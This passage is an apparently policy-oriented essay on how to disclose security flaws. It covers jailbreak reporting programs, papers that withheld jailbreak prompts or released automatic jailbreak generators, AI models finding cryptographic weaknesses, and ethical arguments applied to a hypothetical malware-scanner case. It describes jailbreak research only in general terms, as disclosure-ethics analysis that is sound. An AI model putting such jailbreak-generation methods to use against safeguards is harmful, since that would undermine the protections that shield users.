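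If all four companies used the scale, they would share a definition of severity and could limit their disagreements to particular scores. Each might still understate the severity of its own model's weaknesses. The scale also doesn't settle what to do about a jailbreak that has no fix. Anthropic treats the lack of a fix as a reason to raise the severity level, but a higher level could be an argument for either more secrecy or an earlier warning.

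Anthropic's program for reporting such jailbreaks helps more directly when a weakness affects several vendors, because researchers may tell the other affected companies, though they must coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic. One version of the terms for the company's general bug bounty is stricter. In it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing, not even that a vulnerability exists, until it has confirmed in writing that they may. When Anthropic finds a vulnerability itself, it gives the vendor a deadline, but an outside researcher who has to wait for written confirmation has no equivalent way to put pressure on Anthropic.

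### One report for many companies

Warning everyone affected by a jailbreak takes a lot of paperwork. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

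FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, lets people report a flaw through one form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It turns the answers into a standard report that other software can read. It also suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. The tool doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that would attract attackers.

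CERT/CC is one possible recipient of these reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's staff will review them, look for the same weakness in other vendors' products and, if they think it is justified, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also issue CVE records, which would reach customers who rely on automated checks.

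FLARE-AI therefore does most to correct the assumption that one vendor is responsible. It also accepts flaws of every kind, so a company can't keep a problem out of the system by declaring that it isn't a vulnerability, though the company can still ignore the report. Sending a report to four companies at once does not make them agree on the flaw's severity or on a common deadline, and it may make a leak more likely unless somebody coordinates their responses.

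At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions on real flaws and corrected what confused them, but left it to future work to test whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool is also for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots. The university team would probably do better to take its scanner result directly to CERT/CC, since it handled the Cylance case.

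Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to coordinate the disclosure of jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a standard scale with help from outside experts, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a single time-limited embargo. Afterward it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from money the AI companies had contributed, and release figures on how common and how severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

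The idea follows an earlier proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. Myers reports that researchers including Longpre were discussing that center with possible partners. The idea also differs from Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the US government opened in 2026. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Gold Eagle uses AI to find and patch software vulnerabilities. It was not set up to make AI companies act on jailbreaks.

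In theory, the clearinghouse would handle multiple vendors and disagreements over severity better than any of the other schemes, because one body would notify everyone and assign one grade. Its success would depend largely on whether the companies accepted its grades. They would fund the rewards and help write the scale, which could give them influence over the organization judging their products. The clearinghouse would also need a rule for when a company misses the common deadline, since publishing on time would expose that company's users and waiting would leave everyone else uninformed.

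A clearinghouse could measure how often jailbreaks turn out to be unfixable and how often other people find them, though it couldn't prevent either. If it retested each jailbreak a few months after the fix, with variations the companies hadn't seen, it could also measure how long fixes last. Bargury, Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree about that, and the sensible length for an embargo depends on the answer.

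## Publishing a finding without the method

A researcher can publish part of a finding. The university team could announce that the scanner has a weakness, how often it fails, or which class of files it misses, without releasing the files themselves. It could still send the vendor everything privately. The table shows what different readers could do with each level of detail if the team published it.

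| Published | A buyer | The vendor | Another researcher | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Ask the vendor about it | Very little | Begin a separate test | Decide whether to look for it |
| Rate | Decide how much extra protection to buy | See how large the problem is | Run a similar test, but not the same one | Judge which product is the easier target |
| Class | Handle that type of file more carefully | Collect such files and retrain | Test new files of that type | Search in the right place |
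| Inputs | Check whether an update blocks them | Block them and retrain | Repeat the test exactly | Use them at once |
| Tool | Test the scanner on new files, given enough skill | Test the retrained model on new files | Measure how long a fix lasts | Produce new files at will |

Other researchers lose the most when the team withholds its test files. A hospital gets most of what it needs from the miss rate, and the vendor can get the files privately. But if another laboratory tested the scanner on its own 1,000 files and measured a 25% miss rate, nobody could tell whether the first team had made a mistake or chosen harder files.

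The team also has to decide whether to name the product. If it reports a 40% miss rate without naming the scanner, it avoids directing attackers to the scanner's customers, but hospitals can't tell whether they use it.

### How bare news can guide attackers

Attackers may learn from a scanner's miss rate that it is worth trying to get a file past the scanner, though they can't learn from it how to do so. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this sort of risk an information hazard, meaning a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

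Bostrom distinguished several types of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The 400 missed files are a data hazard. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. He noted that merely showing that something is possible can help others decide to attempt it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that was already available. People who want to do harm have many options, and they can search faster if they know which ones worry the experts.

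Announcing that a weakness exists can lead an attacker to search for it, even if the announcement reveals nothing about the method. In an invented example, a criminal group thinks there is a 10% chance that a product has a serious weakness. A search would cost $20,000 and would find the weakness 60% of the time if it existed, and the group could then make $100,000 from it. The expected return is 0.1 × 0.6 × $100,000, or $6,000, so the group doesn't search. If a trustworthy team then announces that the weakness exists, the expected return rises to $60,000 and the search becomes worthwhile.

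The effect of publishing a finding without the method depends on how surprising the finding is. Attackers already assume that every malware scanner misses something, so learning that a particular scanner does would hardly change their plans. Learning of a weakness in something that experts had trusted for decades could change their plans a great deal.

Naming the category of failure also shortens an attacker's search. If the scanner's misses could fall into any of 20 categories and each takes a week to examine, finding the right one takes 10.5 weeks on average, compared with one week for an attacker who already knows the category.

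### Two papers that withheld their prompts

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested how three leading chatbots responded to repeated attempts to get harmful help. The paper gives the success rate and the general kinds of approach that worked. It withholds the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals. It also withholds the exact prompts, because they could help attackers without adding much for research. Researchers can ask for the full materials, but only "verified AI safety researchers" can get summaries of the two withheld goals. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the chatbots' developers before publishing, because the general approaches were already widely known and the tests had revealed no new technical vulnerability.

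These reasons don't fit together well. If attackers could have learned something new from the exact wording, the developers probably could have too, since it had worked on their models. A developer that knew the general approach could still have used the examples to find out why its defenses had failed. Sending the examples to developers privately would have taken little effort and informed few attackers, if any.

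*ADVERSA* relies on the class being known, while *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) presents a new way to generate jailbreaks automatically. Its authors contacted the providers of public AI assistants before releasing their code. They withheld the prompts that the code had generated and redacted their examples. They give three reasons for disclosing the method:

- Anyone who has the idea can implement it without much difficulty, so other people would plausibly discover it anyway.
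- Developers can take the risk into account before they release more models of the type that the method uses.
- Developers can train models on the generated prompts to make them more resistant.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an idea can be easy to carry out but hard to think of. If the idea is easy to carry out, the paper is an idea hazard, and withholding the prompts removes little of the risk. The other two reasons are better because they depend on what developers can do with the information rather than what attackers already know.

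Both papers withheld prompts but released software that can produce more. Beginners have no prompt to copy, but competent attackers can run the software, which may keep producing new prompts after a developer has blocked the old ones.

*Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* describes how Failure-First, a research project that has cataloged 82 jailbreak techniques, published what it had learned from its own attack generator but withheld the code and starting prompts. Before publishing, the project's researchers ask whether a finding would create a capability for harm that isn't already public, and how little they can disclose while still helping defenders.

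Failure-First also calls "the attackers already know" the strongest argument for disclosure. This argument is consistent with withholding prompts only if attackers know the general techniques but not the most effective wording. The project does not show that they lack the wording, and it admits that deciding what to withhold is a judgment call.

### HAWK, published in full

In two cryptography cases from 2026, an AI model helped find a weakness, and the model's developer had to decide how much to publish. The cases don't concern AI security tools, but they show what outsiders gain and lose when a finder withholds the method.

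HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to check who sent a message and whether anyone had altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many signature schemes now in use. They had entered it in a NIST competition, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a faster attack on HAWK. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found it in about 60 hours of work with one researcher, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

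Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. When it later published a full paper with demonstration code, it also announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could run the code and check that it recovered keys. The code took a few hours to recover them on a weakened version of HAWK that the designers had provided for such tests.

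The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. The French article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* attributes the withdrawal to the attack. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security, but Green pointed out that it would also have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the reason for using it. Leiden University, where some of the designers work, acknowledged the weakness publicly in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

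Full publication did little harm in this case because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so attackers had no one to use the method against. NIST and the designers also learned of the problem before anyone had installed the scheme. The university team's scanner already protects hospitals, so HAWK is a poor precedent for publishing the 400 files.

Publishing a method doesn't always make a result easy to check, either. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody can run this attack because it would take about 2⁸⁹ operations, and two of the company's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green adds that even a proof checked by computer can mislead if the theorem is badly stated, so experts still have to read it.

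In the same announcement, Anthropic gave figures for attacks on shortened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, but not the methods. It withheld them because it still had work to do to understand the results, which it planned to publish later. Until then, readers had to take the figures on trust, though this mattered little because the attacks did not extend to the full ciphers.

### The December 2026 joint statement

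In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had independently discovered flaws in the mathematics behind part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

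The statement discloses only that the weaknesses exist and the very broad class they belong to, but defenders can still act on it. NIST has approved post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. An organization can therefore protect itself by switching to them without knowing what is wrong with its old system. The scanner's customers have no such replacement.

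Some public announcement was also necessary. A vendor can send out a fix for a weakness in its own product, but no single company can replace the cryptography that the whole internet uses. The users have to switch themselves, so they need to know there is a reason to hurry.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the people who run the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. In its guidance, the agency told them to find and remove several unapproved methods.

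The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) describes what companies did the next day. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, moved its deadline for the full switch from 2029 to 2027. Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, planned to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February. Neither needed the attack method to do this. The timing suggests the warning prompted these plans, though both may have been preparing such changes already.

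Outsiders still could not tell how urgent the problem was. The NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its notice, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

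The NSA release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) cited the new discoveries alongside existing worries about quantum computers, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Secrets that must last for 20 years could be in serious danger even if nobody can read them today. But the public statements gave a company with limited money little help in deciding which systems to replace first.

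Replacing a system also carries some risk. Schneier wrote that the advice surprised him and that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. HAWK, which was also designed to resist quantum computers, failed after two years of review. NIST's approved standards have had more scrutiny, but an outsider can't compare the risk of an undiscovered weakness in a new algorithm with the risk of an undisclosed weakness in an old one.

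### What the news gave to other laboratories

The December statement is a much clearer idea hazard than an announcement that a scanner misses files. Other laboratories with strong models now know that a search for weaknesses in widely used cryptography can succeed. They also know that two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that success does not depend on one unusual researcher or model.

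Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, soon gave outsiders more clues. It said it understood that the advance applied to at least one widely used public-key system and used classical methods, which need no quantum computer (The Hacker News). Public-key systems let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Only a handful are in wide use, so someone trying to repeat the discovery would have far fewer possibilities to check.

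The companies may have withheld the discovery dates to limit this effect, though they do not give this reason. If rivals knew that a certain model had taken three days, they could estimate how much the same search would cost them.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is close to the first premise of the information-asymmetry argument, but the companies use it to justify looking for weaknesses, not publishing them. It can also support keeping the method secret, because if adversaries will probably discover it eventually, delaying them gives defenders more time to switch.

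### The costs of withholding

When a team publishes a finding but keeps its files secret, readers have to trust that it didn't make a mistake, choose unrealistic files or exaggerate. AI companies also benefit commercially when people think their models can do remarkable things. The US government acted on the December findings, which is good evidence that the findings matter, but other people have to trust the government's judgment too.

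The scanner's vendor could exploit the same uncertainty by replying that the 40% figure came from files no real attacker would send. The team could not refute this in public without showing some of those files. In the Cylance case, CERT/CC reported both the finders' success rate and the vendor's lower one, and judged that either was serious. An intermediary like this makes denial harder if it is willing to take the case.

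Secrecy also leaves room for rumor. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) describes unfounded claims that spread alongside the true ones, some apparently based on a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Some people said that encryption had been "cracked," but as far as Zvi could tell, it had not. A fuller statement might have prevented some of these rumors, but it would also have given attackers more information.

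People who know the details have an advantage over everyone else. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by company employees and researchers who said they had seen the findings. But Mozilla, which has to protect its browser's users, said nobody had shared the discovery with it.

Such knowledge can also be worth money. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief notes that the joint statement does not say whether the weaknesses affect it. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% and then fell back the same day. Someone who knew the answer could have traded on it, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

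### Hash commitments

Cryptography can partly make up for the lack of trust. A hash commitment lets researchers prove later that they had certain information on a certain date. They put the information in a file and publish the file's hash, the same kind of fingerprint that defenders use to recognize malware. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash or make a different file with the same hash. When the researchers release the file, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

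An early version of the idea dates to 1610, when Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as a scrambled series of letters. He revealed the sentence months later, which let him establish that he had made the observation first without telling rivals what it was in the meantime.

The university team could put its 400 files and test records into one archive, add a long random number, and publish the archive's hash with the 40% result. The random number matters when the secret is easy to guess. If the team hashed only the name of one of 20 categories, without a random number, an attacker could hash all 20 names and see which one matched.

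The team should not publish a separate hash for each file. If VirusTotal already has a copy of a file, someone with the right access can use the hash to download it, as Joyce and colleagues' dataset shows.

A hash commitment would stop the team from replacing its files after the vendor objected. It would not show that the files got past the scanner, because the hash of a worthless archive looks like the hash of a genuine one. Nobody can check the hash until the team releases the archive, so a commitment is of little use for material the team never intends to publish.

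### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that two balls have different colors. Ben holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would guess correctly half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colors differ, but he hasn't learned what they are.

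*Cheesecloth*, a 2023 paper by Cuéllar and colleagues, presents proofs of this kind for real software vulnerabilities, including a famous one in OpenSSL. Each proof shows that the finder knows an input that makes a particular program misbehave, without revealing the input.

This would be harder for the scanner, because a proof has to refer to an exact version of the program and reproduce its calculations, which can take a lot of computing power for a large model. A proof could in principle show that 400 of 1,000 secret files got past the scanner, but it could not easily show that the files were malicious, since no simple formula defines malware, or that the team had chosen them fairly. The vendor would be most likely to dispute those last two points.

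Cryptographers can sometimes use a simpler test. An outsider creates a new secret key and challenges the finder to forge a signature without seeing the key. A successful forgery is convincing and need not reveal the method. But the test works only if the attack is practical to run, and passing it reveals which algorithm is weak. Any proof, even one that hides the method, also gives attackers stronger evidence that a search for the weakness will succeed. A finder who wants to reduce the idea hazard may therefore have a reason not to prove the claim publicly.

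### Vetted access

Under vetted access, the finder shows everything to a few trusted people, who then tell the public what they concluded. These reviewers can judge whether the finder chose its files fairly, which a mathematical proof can't show. Failure-First proposes a version in which papers present the general findings, while affected providers and qualified researchers receive restricted reports.

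It is difficult to decide who should see the withheld material. Owiredu-Ashley offers materials to verified researchers but does not explain how anyone becomes verified. A finder who selects the reviewers can choose friendly ones, and well-known institutions will probably get access more easily than small companies or independent critics. Each additional reviewer also makes a leak more likely.

An independent panel could reduce some of this bias. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed a separate set of papers that Anthropic published on November 30 and concluded that the attack they describe needs far more computing power than is available (The Hacker News). Those papers were public, but a similar group could examine a secret finding and publish only its verdict.

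The team could ask CERT/CC or another university to run the 400 files through the scanner and check how the team chose them. The reviewer could then publish the miss rate it measured, its opinion of the test and the scanner's version. Hospitals would have a figure that didn't depend only on the team's word, and the vendor would find it harder to dismiss.

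## Does it excuse the publisher that others already know?

Even if the university team could prove that attackers already know how to get files past the scanner, it would still have to decide whether it may publish. People who answer that "others already know" often run together three different defenses:

- Publication makes no difference to the harm.
- Publication makes a difference, but it does more good than harm.
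- The attacker, not the publisher, is responsible for the harm.

Suppose criminals would break into 40 hospitals next year if the team kept quiet. If they broke into the same 40 after publication, publishing would have made no difference. If publication enabled 5 more break-ins but warned enough hospitals to prevent 15, the total would fall to 30, and the team could say it had done more good than harm. If the total rose to 60, the team's only defense would be that criminals had committed the break-ins.

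What attackers already know directly affects whether publication makes a difference. The balance of good and harm also depends on how well defenders can respond, as in the numerical model. But attackers' prior knowledge is irrelevant to the defense that blames the attacker, because a team could use that defense just as well after publishing an attack nobody else had thought of. So a researcher who begins with "they already know" and falls back on "blame the criminals" has switched to a different argument.

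### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons (2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It"). The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same thing. Yet the excuse is hard to refute for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. As Kagan (2011) explains, the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, but no single person's act seems to change them.

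Glover distinguished making no difference from making a difference too small to notice. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty about doing it again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers have still lost their lunches. Glover concluded that each bandit's act counts as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero, and called this the principle of divisibility.

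The harm from security papers can add up in the same way when AI models learn from them. If 100 papers together gave beginners a working attack, each would contribute about a hundredth of the harm. The publisher would still need to justify that share, which may be easy if the paper also helps defenders.

Glover contrasted the beans with an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is winning by thousands doesn't affect who wins. If every attacker already had the 400 files, releasing them would be like casting that vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, explains that Glover largely defended the consequentialist view. On this view, an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but people often overlook some of an act's effects.

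For example, a scientist who turns down the weapons job may make such work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and could do useful research instead. Similarly, a team that releases working files may encourage other teams to release theirs, including files that attackers don't have. Glover admitted that side effects won't always settle the matter, since the scientist might have no influence, a large family to support and little chance of another job.

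The publisher's excuse also differs from the scientist's, which is that someone else will do the same job. An attacker who has the 400 files probably won't give them to everybody, as the team is considering doing. The excuse fits better if another research team is about to publish the same files, but publishing three months before that team still gives criminals an extra three months.

Some researchers may take the opposite position and refuse to publish anything that could help an attacker, whatever the consequences. Glover called this kind of view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people may suffer for the researcher's moral purity. The team's choice here is easier, since it can warn hospitals about the miss rate without giving anyone the files.

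### Harm that several people cause together

If two research teams release the same 400 files on the same day, each can truthfully say that criminals would have got the files anyway. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither makes a difference, given the other. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither person acts wrongly, and argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

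Parfit thought some people connected with a harm are not responsible for it. In another of his cases, a man has drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by killing the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the second person should do it, because the man was about to die anyway and the poisoner is the real murderer. This is good support for a publisher who says others already know, but only if the harm is unavoidable. If a thousand criminals don't yet have the files, the harm they would do with them is still avoidable.

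Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to what people do together, writing that "the mistake was mine." He now thought it was enough to judge each person's act by its expected results, given what that person had reason to believe. This doesn't excuse the two teams, because neither can be sure what the other will do. Suppose one team thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will hold back. In the earlier example with invented figures, releasing the files produced about 13 extra successful attackers. This team's release would then be expected to add about 1.3 successful attackers.

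Parfit illustrated the point with a flooded mine. Rescuers don't know which of two shafts the miners are in, and each is equally likely. Closing one gate saves all ten miners if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they are certain to learn later that another choice would have saved one more person.

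A team that doesn't know how many attackers have the files is in a similar position. It can publish the miss rate and send the files only to the vendor. If every attacker turns out to have had the files, releasing them would have helped other researchers more, but the team's choice was still reasonable.

### Is only the attacker responsible?

A criminal who breaks into a hospital is responsible for the break-in, but the publisher may be responsible too. After Microsoft used the language of criminal enforcement in a dispute over disclosure, it clarified that it would not pursue people for doing or publishing security research. It kept the right to work with law enforcement when someone breaks the law and harms customers. The legal site Lawfare argues that Microsoft should have drawn this line from the start. The line makes sense for prosecutors, but people can share moral responsibility for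 a harm without committing a crime.

Uniacke (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, gives the example of a careful bartender who will almost certainly, one day, serve somebody who then drives drunk. Uniacke suggests we are accountable for what another person does if we can reasonably foresee it and provide the means or opportunity. On this view, the bartender has to consider the harm beforehand, be able to justify taking the risk, and try to prevent the harm, but is not as guilty as the driver.

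In another chapter of the book, Miller states a principle against foreseeably giving others the means to do great harm deliberately. The principle isn't absolute, since it is presumably acceptable to give guns to the police. By this standard, what attackers already know matters a good deal, because the team can't give people means they already have, but it does give the files to everyone who lacked them.

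Some people would still give less weight to a harm that depends on somebody else's crime. Douglas, in a chapter on weighing expected benefits and harms, shows how a calculation could include such discounts but doesn't decide whether they are justified. Suppose releasing the files would prevent 30 break-ins and enable 50. If the team counted those 50 at half weight, as 25, the release would seem justified, even though 20 more hospitals would suffer break-ins than if the team had kept the files private.

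### Harm that the publisher foresees but does not intend

The doctrine of double effect offers a more limited defense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Uniacke lists four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
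2. The person does not intend the harm.
3. The good result does not come about through the harm.
4. The good result is important enough to justify the harm.

Publishing a true test result is at least neutral, and the team doesn't want anyone to attack a hospital. The third condition distinguishes two ways of pressuring a vendor. A team that publishes the 40% figure may hope that bad publicity will lead to a fix, which could happen even if no attacker ever used the weakness. But if it releases the files so that a wave of attacks will force the vendor to act, it is using the attacks as a means, which the doctrine rules out even if total harm would fall.

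The doctrine also requires people to avoid the harm if they can get the good result without it. If publishing the miss rate is enough to get hospitals to protect themselves, the team can't excuse also releasing the files by saying it didn't intend the attacks.

Uniacke doesn't think publishing dangerous research is a typical case for the doctrine of double effect, because the harm is uncertain and depends on someone else's choice. Consequentialists reject the doctrine altogether, since a patient loses just as much whether or not the publisher intended the loss.

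### The duty to warn

Uniacke's main example is a driver with failed brakes who swerves toward one pedestrian to avoid oncoming traffic and several children. Swerving may be permissible, but the driver must still try to warn the pedestrian, perhaps by sounding the horn. Similarly, a team whose publication puts hospitals at risk ought to make sure the hospitals hear about it.

Hospitals are owed a warning even if the team publishes nothing, because they rely on a tool that often fails. The duty to warn them falls first on the vendor, which sold them the scanner and knows who they are. eWeek's editorial *Security* found no moral justification for a vendor withholding information its corporate customers need to protect themselves. The team's duty is weaker because it sold the hospitals nothing and didn't cause the weakness, but it may be the only party outside the vendor that knows about it.

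The duty to warn hospitals becomes more urgent as more attackers learn of the weakness. Hospitals may lose little by waiting two months for a fix if nobody is using the weakness, but if several gangs are using it, each week of silence puts more patients at risk. The fact that others already know is therefore a better reason to warn hospitals than to release the files, which most hospitals don't need.

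Silence can be wrong. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* compares a getaway driver, who intentionally helps cause a bank robbery, with a board member who knows of a company's serious wrongdoing and tells nobody. The board member may neither cause nor intend the wrongdoing, but still seems complicit. The paper explains this complicity as a failure to fulfil a duty to speak. It leaves open exactly who has such duties, but suggests that people should take reasonable care not to create or confirm false beliefs through what they do or fail to do.

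By that standard, the team's history with the scanner matters. If the team had published a favorable review last year, hospitals might still be relying on it, and by staying silent the team would fail to correct a false belief it had helped create. A team that has never commented on the scanner has less to correct. The vendor has the most to correct if it keeps advertising a miss rate of one in a hundred without mentioning the other test.

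### Victims of publication and victims of silence

If criminals use the published files to break into a hospital, investigators may trace the attack to the team's release. If the team keeps quiet and criminals break into a hospital that would otherwise have added a second scanner, probably nobody will connect the attack with the team's silence. A researcher who fears blame therefore has a reason to prefer silence, even if it leads to more attacks.

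This isn't a good reason to give the victims of publication more weight. When the team decides, it usually can't name the victims on either side. Parfit mentions a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later. The victim may never learn the cause, but has still been seriously harmed.

The severity of each person's harm is a better reason for treating the two groups differently. Munoz Darde discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most of us would interrupt it, however many people were watching. Similarly, a grave danger to a few patients might outweigh a small saving for thousands of hospitals.

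But silence could also gravely harm patients, and then the number harmed matters. Parfit (1978) argued in *Innumerate ethics* that rescuers who would lose nothing themselves should save the larger group. Unlike people harmed by silence, those attacked using the published files can complain that the team gave their attackers the means. That complaint is about what the team did, and it would be just as strong if nobody ever learned the victims' names.

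### When consequences and duties disagree

Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, described a case in which the two kinds of reasoning lead to opposite conclusions. Researchers find a vulnerability in a wireless medical implant. Its maker has gone out of business, so nobody can fix it, but patients are still receiving the device, which adds ten years to their lives. By assumption, nobody will ever exploit the vulnerability, even if the researchers publish it, and the security field would learn nothing new from publication. Telling a large group of doctors would eventually inform the public, so the researchers must tell everyone or no one.

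Patients who learn of the vulnerability may live in fear, or have the device removed and die sooner. A consequentialist therefore keeps quiet. Someone who reasons from duties tells the patients, because they have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies, even if most would rather not know. Kohno and colleagues don't say which answer is right. No attack will ever happen in this scenario, so what adversaries know can't settle the question.

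Small changes to the facts can bring the consequentialist and duty-based answers closer. The consequentialist answer relies partly on the assumption that most patients would prefer not to know. If most wanted to know, their preferences would count in favor of disclosure. And if disclosure led attackers to compromise more devices, someone who reasons from duties would also have to consider the rights of those patients. Publication could do harm even without telling attackers anything new because, as Kohno and colleagues add, adversaries who already know of a vulnerability might feel more comfortable using it once it is public.

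A duty to keep a promise can also conflict with preventing harm. In another case from Kohno and colleagues, a conference reviewer reads a confidential paper about a serious vulnerability in a product made by the reviewer's employer. Telling the employer would protect millions of users but break a promise of confidentiality that the employer had approved. Kohno and colleagues conclude that the reviewer should tell the employer if only consequences matter, but should stay silent if duties come first. A researcher who has signed a vendor's nondisclosure agreement and then wants to warn customers faces much the same conflict.

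In the ordinary case, where the manufacturer will neither ignore the report nor sue, researchers following either approach should notify it before telling the public. Kohno and colleagues also warn against choosing a framework because it supports a decision already made.

### Four versions of the scanner case

If only one hostile state knows of the scanner's weakness, releasing the files would give them to thousands of criminals for the first time. The premise that publication adds little to what attackers can do is then false, which is reason enough not to release the files. The hospitals still need a warning, particularly if the state is spying on them. The team can publish the miss rate or, if it knows which hospitals are affected, tell them privately.

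When the vendor has refused to fix the scanner, the duty to warn decides the case, because hospitals are unlikely to hear about the problem unless the team tells them. Kohno and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a company ignores security problems and would go to court to block publication. They assume that notifying such a company first would do its users the most harm.

However, a refusal doesn't justify releasing the files, because the attacks would hit hospitals that hadn't refused anything. The ethics columnist Cherepanova discusses a company whose staff called a researcher "the villain" for publishing exploit code after a dispute over the company's slow and dismissive reporting process. Cherepanova doubts that the researcher was the only one at fault. The company may have treated the researcher badly, but the researcher still put its customers at risk.

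Because the scanner protects hospitals, the stakes of both publication and silence are higher. Multiplying every benefit and harm by ten would not change which choice is better. The worst possible outcome could follow from either choice, so a cautious team's wish to avoid it above all does not by itself decide between them.

The stakes matter more to Miller's principle against providing the means to do great harm. The principle clearly applies when patients could die, and might not apply to a scanner that protected only saved video games. Under this principle, the files should not be released. How soon to publish the miss rate depends on whether defenders can act. A hospital may need weeks to test a second scanner on its medical equipment, which is a reason to warn hospitals privately before telling everyone.

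If no fix exists, the decision depends on whether anyone other than the vendor can act. Hospitals usually can, so the team should publish the miss rate. If hospitals could do nothing, the case would resemble the medical implant case, and the main reason left for telling them would be their right to know. The files would remain useful to attackers as long as hospitals used the scanner, so releasing them could do great harm even if only a few attackers learned anything new.

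## Who should decide on publication

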